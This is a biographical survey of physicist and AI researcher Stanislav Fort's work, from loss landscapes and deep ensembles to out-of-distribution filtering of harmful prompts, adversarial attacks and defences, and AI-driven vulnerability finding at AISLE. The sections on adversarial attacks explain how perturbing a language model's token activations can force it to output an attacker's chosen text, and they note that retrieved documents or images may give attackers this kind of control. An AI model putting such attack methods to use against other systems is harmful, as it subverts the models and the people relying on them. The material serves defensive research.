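# Stanislav Fort: from physics to neural network research and AI security

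## Physics training and early research at Google and Stanford

Stanislav Fort (Fořt in Czech) is a Czech physicist and artificial intelligence researcher. In his early work, he studied why neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, learn as well as they do. He later studied how attackers can fool them, and then turned to using AI to find and repair security flaws in software, the business of AISLE, a company he co-founded. Cohere, which builds AI models for companies and governments, announced on 13 November 2026 that it had completed its purchase of AISLE and that Fort would become its Vice President, AI Security.

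Fort's own list of his posts gives no dates. His papers and a few public records supply some of them:

- By December 2017 he was at Stanford University, the address on Fort (2017), *Towards understanding feedback from supermassive black holes using convolutional neural networks*.
- In 2019 he was at Google's Zurich office in the Google AI Residency, a research training programme. Notes on two papers of that year record it: Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), *Stiffness*, and Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*.
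- By May 2021 he had been an intern at DeepMind, the London laboratory that later became part of Google DeepMind, according to a note on Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*.
- In 2021 he completed a Stanford PhD in physics with the thesis *Geometric aspects of deep learning*.
- In 2022 his name was on a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the bibliography dblp shows. His list mentions work there on Claude and on the Alignment team.
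- After Anthropic he led the language model team at Stability AI and then did research at Google DeepMind. The order is clear from his list, the dates are not.
- In November 2026 he moved to Cohere with AISLE.

Fort came to AI from astronomy. In a profile for the Bakala Foundation, a Czech organization that supports students abroad, he described his bachelor's and master's degrees in physics and astrophysics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and internships at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Germany and Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy. He had won eight medals at international physics and astronomy olympiads. He had also spent three months at Stanford working on theoretical neuroscience and deep learning, and was a first-year graduate student there at the time of the profile.

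The 2017 paper applied a neural network to astrophysics. Black holes at the centres of galaxy clusters carve cavities in the surrounding gas. These cavities appear as dim patches in X-ray images, and astronomers looked for them by eye. Fort simulated clusters with cavities, degraded the images to the quality of real observations of distant clusters, and trained a neural network to mark the cavities pixel by pixel. The network was faster, more accurate and more stable than visual inspection, though only on simulated data.

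Fort's doctoral supervisor, Surya Ganguli, also came to neural network research from physics. Ganguli, a Stanford professor of applied physics, has a doctorate in string theory and now studies how biological and artificial neural networks learn, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*.

### Parameters, loss and the landscape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture, combines them layer by layer in proportions set by the parameters, and outputs a probability for each class, such as cat, truck or frog. The loss is a number that measures how far those outputs are from the right answers. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them all in many thousands of small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

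*Stiffness*, one of the residency papers, examines a single one of these steps. If g₁ and g₂ are the directions of steepest increase in the loss on two images, a small step of size ε that reduces the loss on the first image changes the loss on the second by about −ε g₁·g₂. When the two directions broadly agree, the step helps with both images, and the network is learning something general. Fort and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Steps helped most within a class, but they also helped across related classes, even though the training labels didn't indicate which classes were related. Once a network began to overfit, fitting its training images more closely at the expense of new ones, the effect faded even within a class.

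The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting a network's loss against the values of all its parameters. With two parameters, it would look like hilly country where height represents loss, and training would be a walk downhill. Real networks have far more parameters. One of the smallest that Fort later studied had about 25,600, so its landscape has that many horizontal directions, and intuitions from ordinary hills tend to be wrong.

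Physicists are used to this kind of object. The energy of a piece of glass depends on the positions of all its atoms, but statistical physics looks for simple regularities in the whole rather than tracking each atom. Ganguli co-wrote *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2019), a review of what these methods offer AI, for a journal of condensed matter physics. Fort's thesis takes both tools and an experimental approach from physics. He measures networks, builds simple models of them, and tests whether the models predict anything new.

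Earlier researchers had found that the loss is high along the straight line between two separately trained networks, but that a curved path of low loss connects them. Fort and Jastrzebski proposed a wedge model, in which the low-loss region consists of many intersecting slabs, each very long in most directions and thin in a few. In a three-dimensional example, the slabs are the three planes on which one coordinate is zero, and the loss is the distance to the nearest plane. The points (0, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 3) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (1, 1, 3), has a loss of 1. A detour through (0, 0, 3), where two of the planes meet, keeps the loss at zero the whole way.

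The two researchers chose the slabs to fit known results rather than deriving them from how networks work, so agreement with those results proves little about the model. Its new predictions are stronger evidence. The model implies that low-loss regions should connect groups of solutions, not just pairs, and the two found such regions in real networks for up to ten solutions.

### Why separate random starts help

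Two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting parameters usually reach about the same accuracy, though they may get different images wrong. A deep ensemble exploits this by averaging the predictions of several such networks. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind and later at Google's Brain team, proposed the method with colleagues in 2017. He went on to work with Fort repeatedly, and the two built a defence against adversarial attacks in 2024.

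Suppose three networks classify the same photograph and give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The ensemble's answer is the mean, 0.6, which shows doubt that a user with only the first network would have missed.

The ensemble's squared error is lower than the networks' average squared error by exactly the variance of their probabilities, which measures how much they disagree. If the photograph shows a cat, the right answer is 1, and the three networks' squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The ensemble's is 0.16. If it shows something else, the three errors average 0.42 and the ensemble's is 0.36. The gain is 0.06 in both cases. If the networks had given 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, it would have been less than 0.0001.

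So an ensemble works best when its members are each accurate but make different mistakes. Bayesian neural networks should in theory supply such members, since they aim to represent every parameter setting that fits the data, weighted by how well it fits. But the popular large-scale versions did worse than deep ensembles, especially on inputs unlike the training images. In *Deep Ensembles* (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan suspected that these versions explored only parameter settings near a single solution.

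To test this, they made variants of one trained network in four ways. They moved its parameters in random directions. They switched off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout. They drew each parameter at random from the range it had covered late in training, and they drew all the parameters together along the few directions in which they had varied most. They compared these variants with networks trained from fresh random starts. They measured diversity as the share of test images to which two networks assigned different labels, adjusted for accuracy because errors alone make a bad network's labels differ from a good one's.

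On CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes), networks trained from fresh starts gave more varied predictions at a given accuracy than any of the four sampling methods. The gap widened with harder tasks and stronger networks. It also appeared on photographs of house numbers, which resembled nothing in the CIFAR-10 training set. On a measure of how much predictions varied within a group, independent networks scored 0.384, variants from random directions 0.155, and variants from the two late-training methods 0.087 and 0.034.

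The shape of the landscape may explain this. A variant has to stay fairly close to its parent, because moving far in a random direction produces a network that no longer classifies well. Within one valley, even large changes to the parameters can leave the predicted labels almost the same, so the variants repeat their parent's mistakes. Training from a new random start leads to another valley, where a different function fits the training images about equally well but misclassifies different images.

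Networks trained from separate starts still don't make completely unrelated mistakes. If they did, two ten-class networks that are each 90% accurate would disagree on about 19% of images, according to a formula that Fort and colleagues derived, but real pairs disagreed less often. Training and running five networks also takes five times as much computation as one.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes this explanation as the common account of why deep ensembles succeed. It also mentions a complication from 2020. After a certain point early in training, runs that differ only in the order and alteration of their images reach solutions with no barrier of high loss between them. This fits an experiment in the appendix of *Deep Ensembles*, where the random starting parameters contributed more diversity than the random order of the images.

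### Training in a random subspace

If good solutions are as plentiful as the wedge model implies, training should not need all of a network's freedom to find one. Write θ for the full list of D parameters and θ0 for their random starting values. Choose a random matrix A with D rows and d columns, keep it fixed, and set

θ = θ0 + Az.

Training now adjusts only z, a list of d numbers, where d is the number of independent directions in which the network can move. Every parameter can still change, but not separately from the others. With d = 2, training explores a randomly oriented plane in D-dimensional space.

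Chunyuan Li and colleagues had shown in 2018 that such training works once d passes a threshold, often a small one. Fort and Scherlis (2018) showed in *The Goldilocks zone* that the threshold depends on where training starts. Neither result explained why a threshold exists. Larsen, Fort, Nic Becker and Ganguli (2021) set out to explain this in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, which appeared at ICLR in 2022.

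They trained image classifiers with between about 20,000 and 270,000 parameters, repeated the training several times at each value of d, and counted how often it reached a given loss. Training almost never reached that loss below the threshold, but almost always did slightly above it. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. The threshold was a small fraction of D. It was higher for lower target losses, and it fell when they first trained the whole network normally for only 4, 8 or 16 steps.

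The explanation is geometric. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly miss another line, but it will hit a plane. The dimensions have to add up: 1 + 1 falls short of 3, and 1 + 2 does not. For a network, one object is the random subspace, of dimension d, and the other is the set of all parameter settings with a low enough loss. That set has an irregular shape and no obvious dimension. A theorem by the mathematician Yehoram Gordon provides a substitute. Project the set onto a sphere around the starting point, and measure its average extent over random directions, a quantity w called the Gaussian width. Then w² plays the part of the dimension, and the threshold is

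d* = D − w².

If a network with 25,600 parameters trained successfully with only 1,000 directions, the low-loss set would have an effective dimension of about 24,600 and would fill nearly the whole view from the starting point. The paper compares searching for this set in random directions to looking in a random direction at night and hoping to see the moon. The chance improves closer to the moon, just as a few steps of ordinary training improve the search by bringing the network closer to the low-loss set.

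A bowl-shaped loss landscape shows where the width comes from. Let R be the distance from the start to the bottom, and let r be the distance from the bottom, in a given direction, at which the loss reaches the target. That direction adds roughly r²/(R² + r²) to the effective dimension, which is almost 1 if the bowl is nearly flat in that direction and almost 0 if it is steep. A bowl that is flat in half its directions should have a threshold near D/2, and this matched simulations. On this account, networks can be trained in few directions because their loss landscapes are flat in most of them.

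Training can miss a solution that the subspace contains, so the measured success rates are lower bounds on how often a solution exists. For real networks, Larsen and colleagues measured the threshold and inferred the width from it, so the theory explains the trends but does not predict the threshold in advance. When they chose the subspace using a record of an earlier full training run, 20 to 60 directions were enough for full accuracy. That requires training the whole network first, and they did not offer the method as a way to save computing.

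The theory is still incomplete. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the threshold and tests them on simplified networks whose layers are purely linear. Even in these networks, the gap between the bounds widened as the number of layers grew, while the measured threshold stayed at 20 or 21.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

During the DeepMind internship, Fort also worked on a method with more immediate uses. Programmers commonly extend a set of training images by randomly cropping and flipping the images, using one altered copy of each per training step. Fort, Andrew Brock and their co-authors tried several copies at once. In one ImageNet test, eight copies per image gave 78.6% accuracy after 128 passes through the data, while one copy gave at best 77.3%, after 512 passes. They concluded that the alterations help on average,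 but that the randomness of using only one copy lowers accuracy.

A classifier with 100 classes will assign one of them to any input, even a picture that belongs to none. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input is of a kind absent from the model's training data. It matters wherever a confident wrong answer is dangerous, as in medicine. Detection is harder when the input resembles the training data. By 2021, telling house numbers apart from CIFAR-100 images was nearly a solved problem, but telling CIFAR-10 images apart from them was much harder, because both datasets consist of similar-looking small photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles, though their classes differ.

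Researchers usually measure a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen familiar image a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the best earlier result was about 85%.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan raised this to 96%. They took a type of image network called a Vision Transformer, which had already been trained on the much larger and more varied ImageNet-21k collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. Its inner layers mapped images of each class to a tight cluster of points, and the detector scored each new image by its distance from the nearest cluster. For comparison, the researchers sorted images from the two collections themselves and also reached about 96%, though they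 did not present this as the limit of human ability.

The network's design and the labels used in pre-training both contributed to the result. Networks of an older design with the same pre-training reached only 82% to 90%, and a Vision Transformer pre-trained without labels reached 89%.

Adding known outliers, one example image from each of the ten unfamiliar classes, raised AUROC further to 98.7%, and ten from each raised it to 99.5%. For CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, providing only the names of the unfamiliar classes raised AUROC from 69% to 95%. The approach also worked on bacterial DNA, where the task is to flag sequences from unfamiliar classes of bacteria. Pre-training raised AUROC there from 66% to 77%, and adding known outliers raised it to 88%.

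The 98.7% figure measures how well the detector rejects classes when it has had an example of each, which is easier than rejecting classes it has never seen. The 96% figure has a milder form of the same problem, because ImageNet-21k includes cars, ships and dogs, so the "unfamiliar" classes were not wholly new to the network.

Later, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced harder tests with new sets of near-miss images for CIFAR and ImageNet. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) argues that networks which differ only in their random seed can sit in very different places on the loss landscape of unfamiliar data, even when all of them do well on familiar data. Because this makes one network's score partly luck, the paper recommends looking at several independently trained networks, returning to the ensembles Fort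 and Lakshminarayanan had studied in 2019.

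## Language models and adversarial attacks: Anthropic, Stability AI and Google DeepMind

### Screening requests at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Fort continued his work on unfamiliar inputs. He was on the Alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended. He co-wrote two Anthropic papers from 2022, each with many other authors.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which is mainly about policy, argues that developers can forecast how far a model's overall loss will fall as they make it larger, but not which specific skills it will gain or what it will output. The predictable improvement encourages rapid development, while the unpredictable skills and outputs make the consequences of a release hard to foresee. Fort was one of many co-authors, and there is no reason to credit the argument to him in particular.

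*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the assistant learned to produce answers that that model scored highly. According to the paper's contribution statement, Fort did the research on out-of-distribution detection, which tested whether a filter could recognise harmful requests. He did not develop the training method.

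Anthropic had one set of conversations in which paid workers asked for help with ordinary text tasks, and another in which they tried to provoke harmful answers. Fort asked whether a detector built only from the first set could pick out prompts from the second. If so, a developer could reject harmful requests without listing them in advance.

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Fort took the activations of the helpful prompts at one layer and computed their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. A new prompt with activations x then gets the score

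(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (x − μ),

where D keeps the variances from Σ and drops the correlations. The score is high when individually ordinary values occur in an unusual combination. Suppose two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they normally rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean on each activation, but the first scores about −1 and the second 18.

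The best detector used the middle layers of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and reached an AUROC of about 85%. Ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94%. With the same number of examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 86%, about the same as the model 4,000 times its size reached without examples.

The filter measures how unusual a request is, which is only a rough guide to harm. It could give a high score to an innocent question on an odd subject and pass a harmful one written in ordinary office language. Bai and colleagues treated filtering as a possible alternative to their main approach, training the assistant itself to decline harmful requests.

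According to his own list, Fort next led the language model team at Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The evidence for this is thin, as the list has only one line about the post, which names no models.

Fort's papers give more detail about when he was at Google DeepMind. In a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, released in December 2023, he states that he did the work independently and had since joined the laboratory. He published from there in August 2024, and by January 2025 he was publishing as an independent researcher again. He lists his subjects at Google DeepMind as language models, security, uncertainty, safety, hallucinations and interpretability, but the best documented result of that period is a defence for image classifiers.

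### Adversarial examples and a scaling law

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may still look like a dog to a person, but the classifier labels it a car. Attackers typically find such changes with the mathematics used in training, but they adjust the picture instead of the network's parameters.

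Researchers define a slight change by a perturbation budget, which is usually 8/255 for small images. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The standard defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training set. It helps, but it takes a lot of computation and is far from a complete solution.

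Fort suspected that these attacks work because the attacker controls far more dimensions than the output has. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the classifier's output is one of ten classes. This ratio is hard to vary much with images, but with a language model an experimenter can easily change how much of the input the attacker controls and how long an output the attacker must dictate.

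A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector of activations. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, let an attacker alter the vectors of the first *a* tokens of a text. The attack succeeded if the model then continued the text with an exact sequence chosen beforehand. He varied *a* and the length of the sequence, and recorded the longest sequence that the attacker could force. The relation was a straight line:

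t_max = κa.

An attacker who controls twice as many input tokens can dictate an output twice as long. The constant κ, the number of output tokens gained per controlled input token, differs between models. Controlling half of the numbers in each token's vector had the same effect as controlling half as many tokens. In one demonstration, changing the 1,024 numbers of a single token made a model answer a simple sum with 40 tokens of a war poem.

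The theory behind κ is a count of bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. A vector of d numbers, each stored with p bits, gives the attacker dp bits. If it takes χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

An attacker who controls a vector of 512 16-bit numbers for each token has 8,192 bits per token to work with. Specifying one output token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. If the attacker must control 20 input bits for each bit of output (χ = 20), controlling one vector is enough to dictate about 26 output tokens.

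Fort found that χ stayed between about 16 and 25 across model families and sizes from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He also tried replacing whole tokens, which lets the attacker change far fewer bits of input. Those attacks were much weaker, as expected from the theory, but each input bit gave the attacker a similar amount of control.

The straight line is less surprising than it looks, since no attacker can fix more bits of output than the input supplies. The steadiness of χ is better evidence that the dimensions matter, although the theory doesn't explain its value, which would be 1 in the simplest case. The models were also small by current standards, and the experiments limited which activations the attacker could change, whereas image attacks limit the size of each change.

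Someone typing into a chatbot can't directly control its activations. But some systems insert encoded images or retrieved documents directly among the activations, and whoever supplies that material may gain this stronger kind of control.

### A defence made of many predictions

People are not fooled by the small changes that fool classifiers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attribute this to differences in how people and classifiers learn. People see an object from many distances and angles while their eyes constantly make small movements, whereas a classifier gets one sharp, still image with a label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to narrow that difference without adversarial training.

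The defence takes a CIFAR image of 32 × 32 pixels and makes versions that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then scales all four to the same size and stacks them into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took ResNet152, a 152-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on these stacks. An attacker has to find a change that works at several resolutions at once.

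The second part uses a property they found in ordinary classifiers. They attached a small classifier to each of many intermediate layers and attacked the network's final answer. The attacks changed the predictions only at the last few layers, so when the network labeled a dog as a car, most intermediate layers still gave "dog". Attacks on early or middle layers had similarly local effects. One network can therefore supply an ensemble of predictions, which the two call a self-ensemble.

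Averaging those predictions, as an ordinary deep ensemble does, would leave an opening, because an attacker could push one member to such an extreme score that it outweighs the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
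2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. Give each class its median score, or its third-highest score in a self-ensemble, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three predictors score "cat", the right answer, and "dog" at (4, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20), the last under an attacker's control. The averages are 2.3 for cat and 7.3 for dog, so the attack succeeds. The first step subtracts each predictor's highest score from both of its scores, giving (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second subtracts each class's highest score, which is already 0, so nothing changes. The medians are then 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins. In a test on ten separate networks with an attack budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with the subtractions in this order and 0% with them reversed.

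On RobustBench, a public ranking of defences with a standard suite of attacks, they reported these robust accuracies at 8/255:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Self-ensemble | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier model | 73.7% | 42.7% |

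The third row would have been remarkable for a method that needed no adversarial training, but the CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images. That leaves a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, more than the gap to the earlier record. For the three combined self-ensembles on CIFAR-100, the paper also lists accuracies of 40.6% and 37.3% under the suite's two component attacks, both below that record. The headline number may be higher because it was measured by running the attacked images through the network again, and the network adds fresh noise on every pass.

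Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they altered images to fool their own model, the changes looked like features of the target class, rather than the static seen in attacks on ordinary classifiers. This suggested that the model relied on features that people would recognise.

### The dispute over the defence

A standard suite of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one defence, so researchers also use adaptive attacks designed for that defence. In November 2024, Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich released an adaptive attack that cut robust accuracy to nearly zero, according to *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024).

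Gradient masking, the fault named in the title, occurs when a defence hides the direction an attack should take without fixing the underlying weakness. Standard attacks then fail, and the defence looks stronger than it is. Random noise can cause this, and so can a rule that takes one middle-ranking score and ignores the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested variants of CrossMax and concluded that masking was very unlikely.

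Fort tried to reproduce the attack shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, could not, and found the reason in the group's code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph, so the changes accumulated. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured total changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four.

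After 20 rounds the total could reach 20 × 8/255 = 160/255, about 63% of the brightness range and enough to turn a mid-grey pixel fully black or white. One attacked image that Fort published had clearly visible changes of 83/255.

Jie Zhang, the attack paper's first author, agreed with the diagnosis by email on 10 December. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." The group then corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, thanked Fort, and said the attack had exceeded its budget tenfold. With the budget enforced, robust accuracy was 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10.

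In his note of 22 January 2025, Fort reported preliminary robustness of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own properly bounded attack. He tested a self-ensemble built from all 54 layers of the ResNet152 model described in the original paper, whereas Tramèr's group had attacked a weaker version from his public demonstration code. The two groups' figures are therefore not directly comparable, and his attack may also have been less effective than theirs. Any such figure is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

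The original claim of near-zero robustness was wrong, and Fort was right to challenge it, but the correction didn't restore the defence's place in the rankings. Even his own preliminary figure, if it is close to 20%, is less than half of the 46% first reported for a self-ensemble, and far below the 42.7% of the adversarially trained model that the defence was supposed to beat. The group's central conclusion, that the defence is not robust, is still correct, although some robustness seems to remain, since 11% or 14% is better than the result for ordinary ensembles, which fall to about zero at this budget.

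Fort also questioned how researchers count successful attacks. In a lecture at EPFL in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed two images that had fooled his model within the budget, one altered from a house towards a road and the other from the sea towards a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in a tiny picture, it seems unfair to count the model's matching answer as an error. But two selected images and a lecture audience can't establish how often this happens. A proper test would use a large random sample of successful attacks and also show people the unaltered pictures.

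### Longer reasoning as a defence

Fort later worked on a different defence, which gives a model more computation when it answers. OpenAI researchers had found that language models resisted many text attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The benefit was small against image attacks, which succeeded 46% of the time against one OpenAI model and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested.

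McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed an explanation in which extra computation helps a model follow an instruction such as "ignore small distortions" only if the model can still interpret the attacked input, which requires having trained on something similar. Models that are already robust should therefore gain most from extra computation. Brian Bartoldson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led the project and proposed the hypothesis, and Fort helped design the experiments and write the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2026.

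The main experiment compared three related models that answer questions about images: one without adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. An attacker altered a picture step by step to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defender added a sentence that contradicted the attacker's answer, and repeated it to use more computation. When the limit on changes to the picture was very large, at 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model. For the model without adversarial training, the number rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. The lightly trained model gained little at that limit but more at 16/255, where the number rose from 19 to 27. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes keep the picture closer to the model's training data.

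When attacks on the most robust model succeeded, they visibly changed the image. To make the model call a football a cube, the attacker had to make the ball look boxy. Successful attacks on Fort's own defence had also tended to resemble the target class.

A second experiment used 200 images that other researchers had attacked in advance, and the models reasoned in writing before answering. Its evidence is weaker. The two adversarially trained models gained 9.5 and 11 percentage points (19 and 22 more correct answers), which McDonald and colleagues counted as statistically significant. The model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points (13 answers), which missed their strict threshold. The differences between these gains are too small to show that robust models benefit more. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points and half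 a point, so size alone did not produce the benefit.

The team also tested a model trained specifically for long reasoning. Thousands of extra tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. On unaltered pictures, without written reasoning, the two adversarially trained models in the second experiment scored about 62%, compared with 69.5% for the model without adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues recommend the approach mainly for models used in security.

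## Finding software flaws with AI: from AISLE to Cohere

In early 2025, soon after the dispute over his image defence, Fort began research at AISLE on an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws in ordinary software. He founded AISLE with Ondrej Vlcek and Jaya Baloo. Vlcek had been chief executive of the Czech antivirus company Avast, and Baloo had led security at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, at Avast and at the software company Rapid7. At AISLE, Vlcek became chief executive, Baloo chief operating officer and Fort chief scientist.

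When Cohere announced its planned purchase of AISLE in October 2026, it gave 2024 as the year the company was founded. But Fort described late summer 2025 as six months into the research, which would mean the work began around February or March 2025. The company launched publicly on 15 or 16 October 2025 (the press release carries both dates), when AISLE (2025) named its founders and several private investors. The investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

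AISLE called its product the first "AI-native cyber reasoning system". The term "cyber reasoning system" comes from a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that could detect, exploit and patch flaws in real time, according to SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities*. Vlcek argued that organizations took 45 days on average to fix even critical flaws, while SecurityWeek put the time attackers need to exploit one at five days. On those figures, a tool that only finds flaws adds to a backlog that is already too long, and AISLE promised to write the repairs as well.

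### From scanning to a tested patch

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that someone could use to steal data, cause a crash or take control. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds or uses it, so they have had zero days to fix it. Once maintainers acknowledge a flaw, it usually gets a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2025-15467. The first number is a year, which matters for the counts below.

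Fort describes the system as a loop that begins by scanning a project's code for suspicious places and analysing them. It then triages them, separating real and serious problems from harmless ones, and where necessary tries to demonstrate that a flaw is real. Finally, it writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and checks that the patch works.

The last stage is needed because a patch can fail to fix the flaw or can break the program. Suppose a program copies each incoming message into a space meant for 100 characters and never checks the length. A longer message will overwrite whatever is next to that space in memory. A patch that rejected every message would remove the flaw but make the program useless, so the check has to confirm that long messages no longer do damage and that ordinary ones still get through. Vlcek told SecurityWeek that AISLE's checking agent can build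 a temporary, isolated copy of the software with the candidate patch and test it. For business customers, AISLE also maintains a model of all the software they run, to catch a patch that would break something elsewhere.

People choose the targets, oversee the system and improve it, but Fort says they don't find the flaws themselves. On prominent projects they also read the patches and reports before sending them, though he says this rarely changes anything. Business customers can decide how much the system may do without approval, and open-source maintainers decide whether to accept a patch.

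### Maintainers as judges

AI researchers usually measure progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Fort (2026) argued in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* that no artificial benchmark captures how hard it is to earn a CVE from a well-secured project. A model's training data may also contain the answers to old problems, and Fort's image defence had shown how misleading a standard test can be. AISLE therefore tested its system on current software and let the maintainers judge the results. Maintainers have little time and good reason to reject doubtful reports, and they decide whether a flaw is real and whether it deserves a CVE.

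The maintainers' verdict is hard to fake, but a count of accepted flaws doesn't include the reports they rejected or the flaws the system missed. Fort concedes that nobody knows how many flaws remain in OpenSSL, his best-known target, so the share that AISLE has removed is unknown.

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code. Fort cites industry estimates that it protects at least two-thirds of internet traffic. Google's security teams and others have audited it for more than two decades, and automated tools have tested it on malformed input for millions of processor-hours.

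By OpenSSL's autumn 2025 security release, four CVEs with 2025 numbers were public. AISLE had found three of them, two of moderate severity and one of low severity. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL published twelve more, ten with 2025 numbers and two with 2026 numbers, and AISLE had reported all of them. AISLE therefore accounted for 13 of the 14 CVEs with 2025 numbers, and for 15 CVEs across the two releases.

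OpenSSL rated one of the January flaws high severity, one moderate and ten low. A researcher from Metadust also reported the moderate one, 33 days after AISLE did. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and OpenSSL had inherited one of those from its predecessor, SSLeay. In five cases, OpenSSL adopted a patch proposed by AISLE's system after people at AISLE and OpenSSL had reviewed it.

Ten of the twelve flaws were rated low severity. Fort argues that even "low" is a selective category at OpenSSL, because the project rejects most reports and fixes many real bugs without giving them a CVE. That is a fair defence of the system's skill, but it doesn't make the ten flaws dangerous. The single high-severity flaw matters more in practice than the other eleven combined. It was in code that reads a standard format for secure messages, and an attacker might have been able to exploit it remotely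 without a valid key. The US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10, and Fort wrote that exploits appeared online soon after publication.

Another objection is that OpenSSL is an easy target despite its fame. One reader of Fort's account suspected that the code was in poor condition, and repeated a claim that none of the twelve flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL. If that is right, the January result of twelve flaws in one release partly reflects the state of OpenSSL's code. The same reader was more impressed by AISLE's results at another project, curl. Fort can also point to more than 100 CVEs in over 30 projects by early 2026, including the Linux kernel and the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The condition of OpenSSL's code would not explain the flaws found in other projects.

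A reader with an academic background objected that researchers often build tools that find the bugs in their own papers and little else, as if they had known beforehand what was there. The variety of the OpenSSL flaws is some evidence that AISLE's tool is not so narrow. The flaws were in several parts of the library and ranged from memory errors to a fault in one encryption mode that left the last few bytes of a message unprotected.

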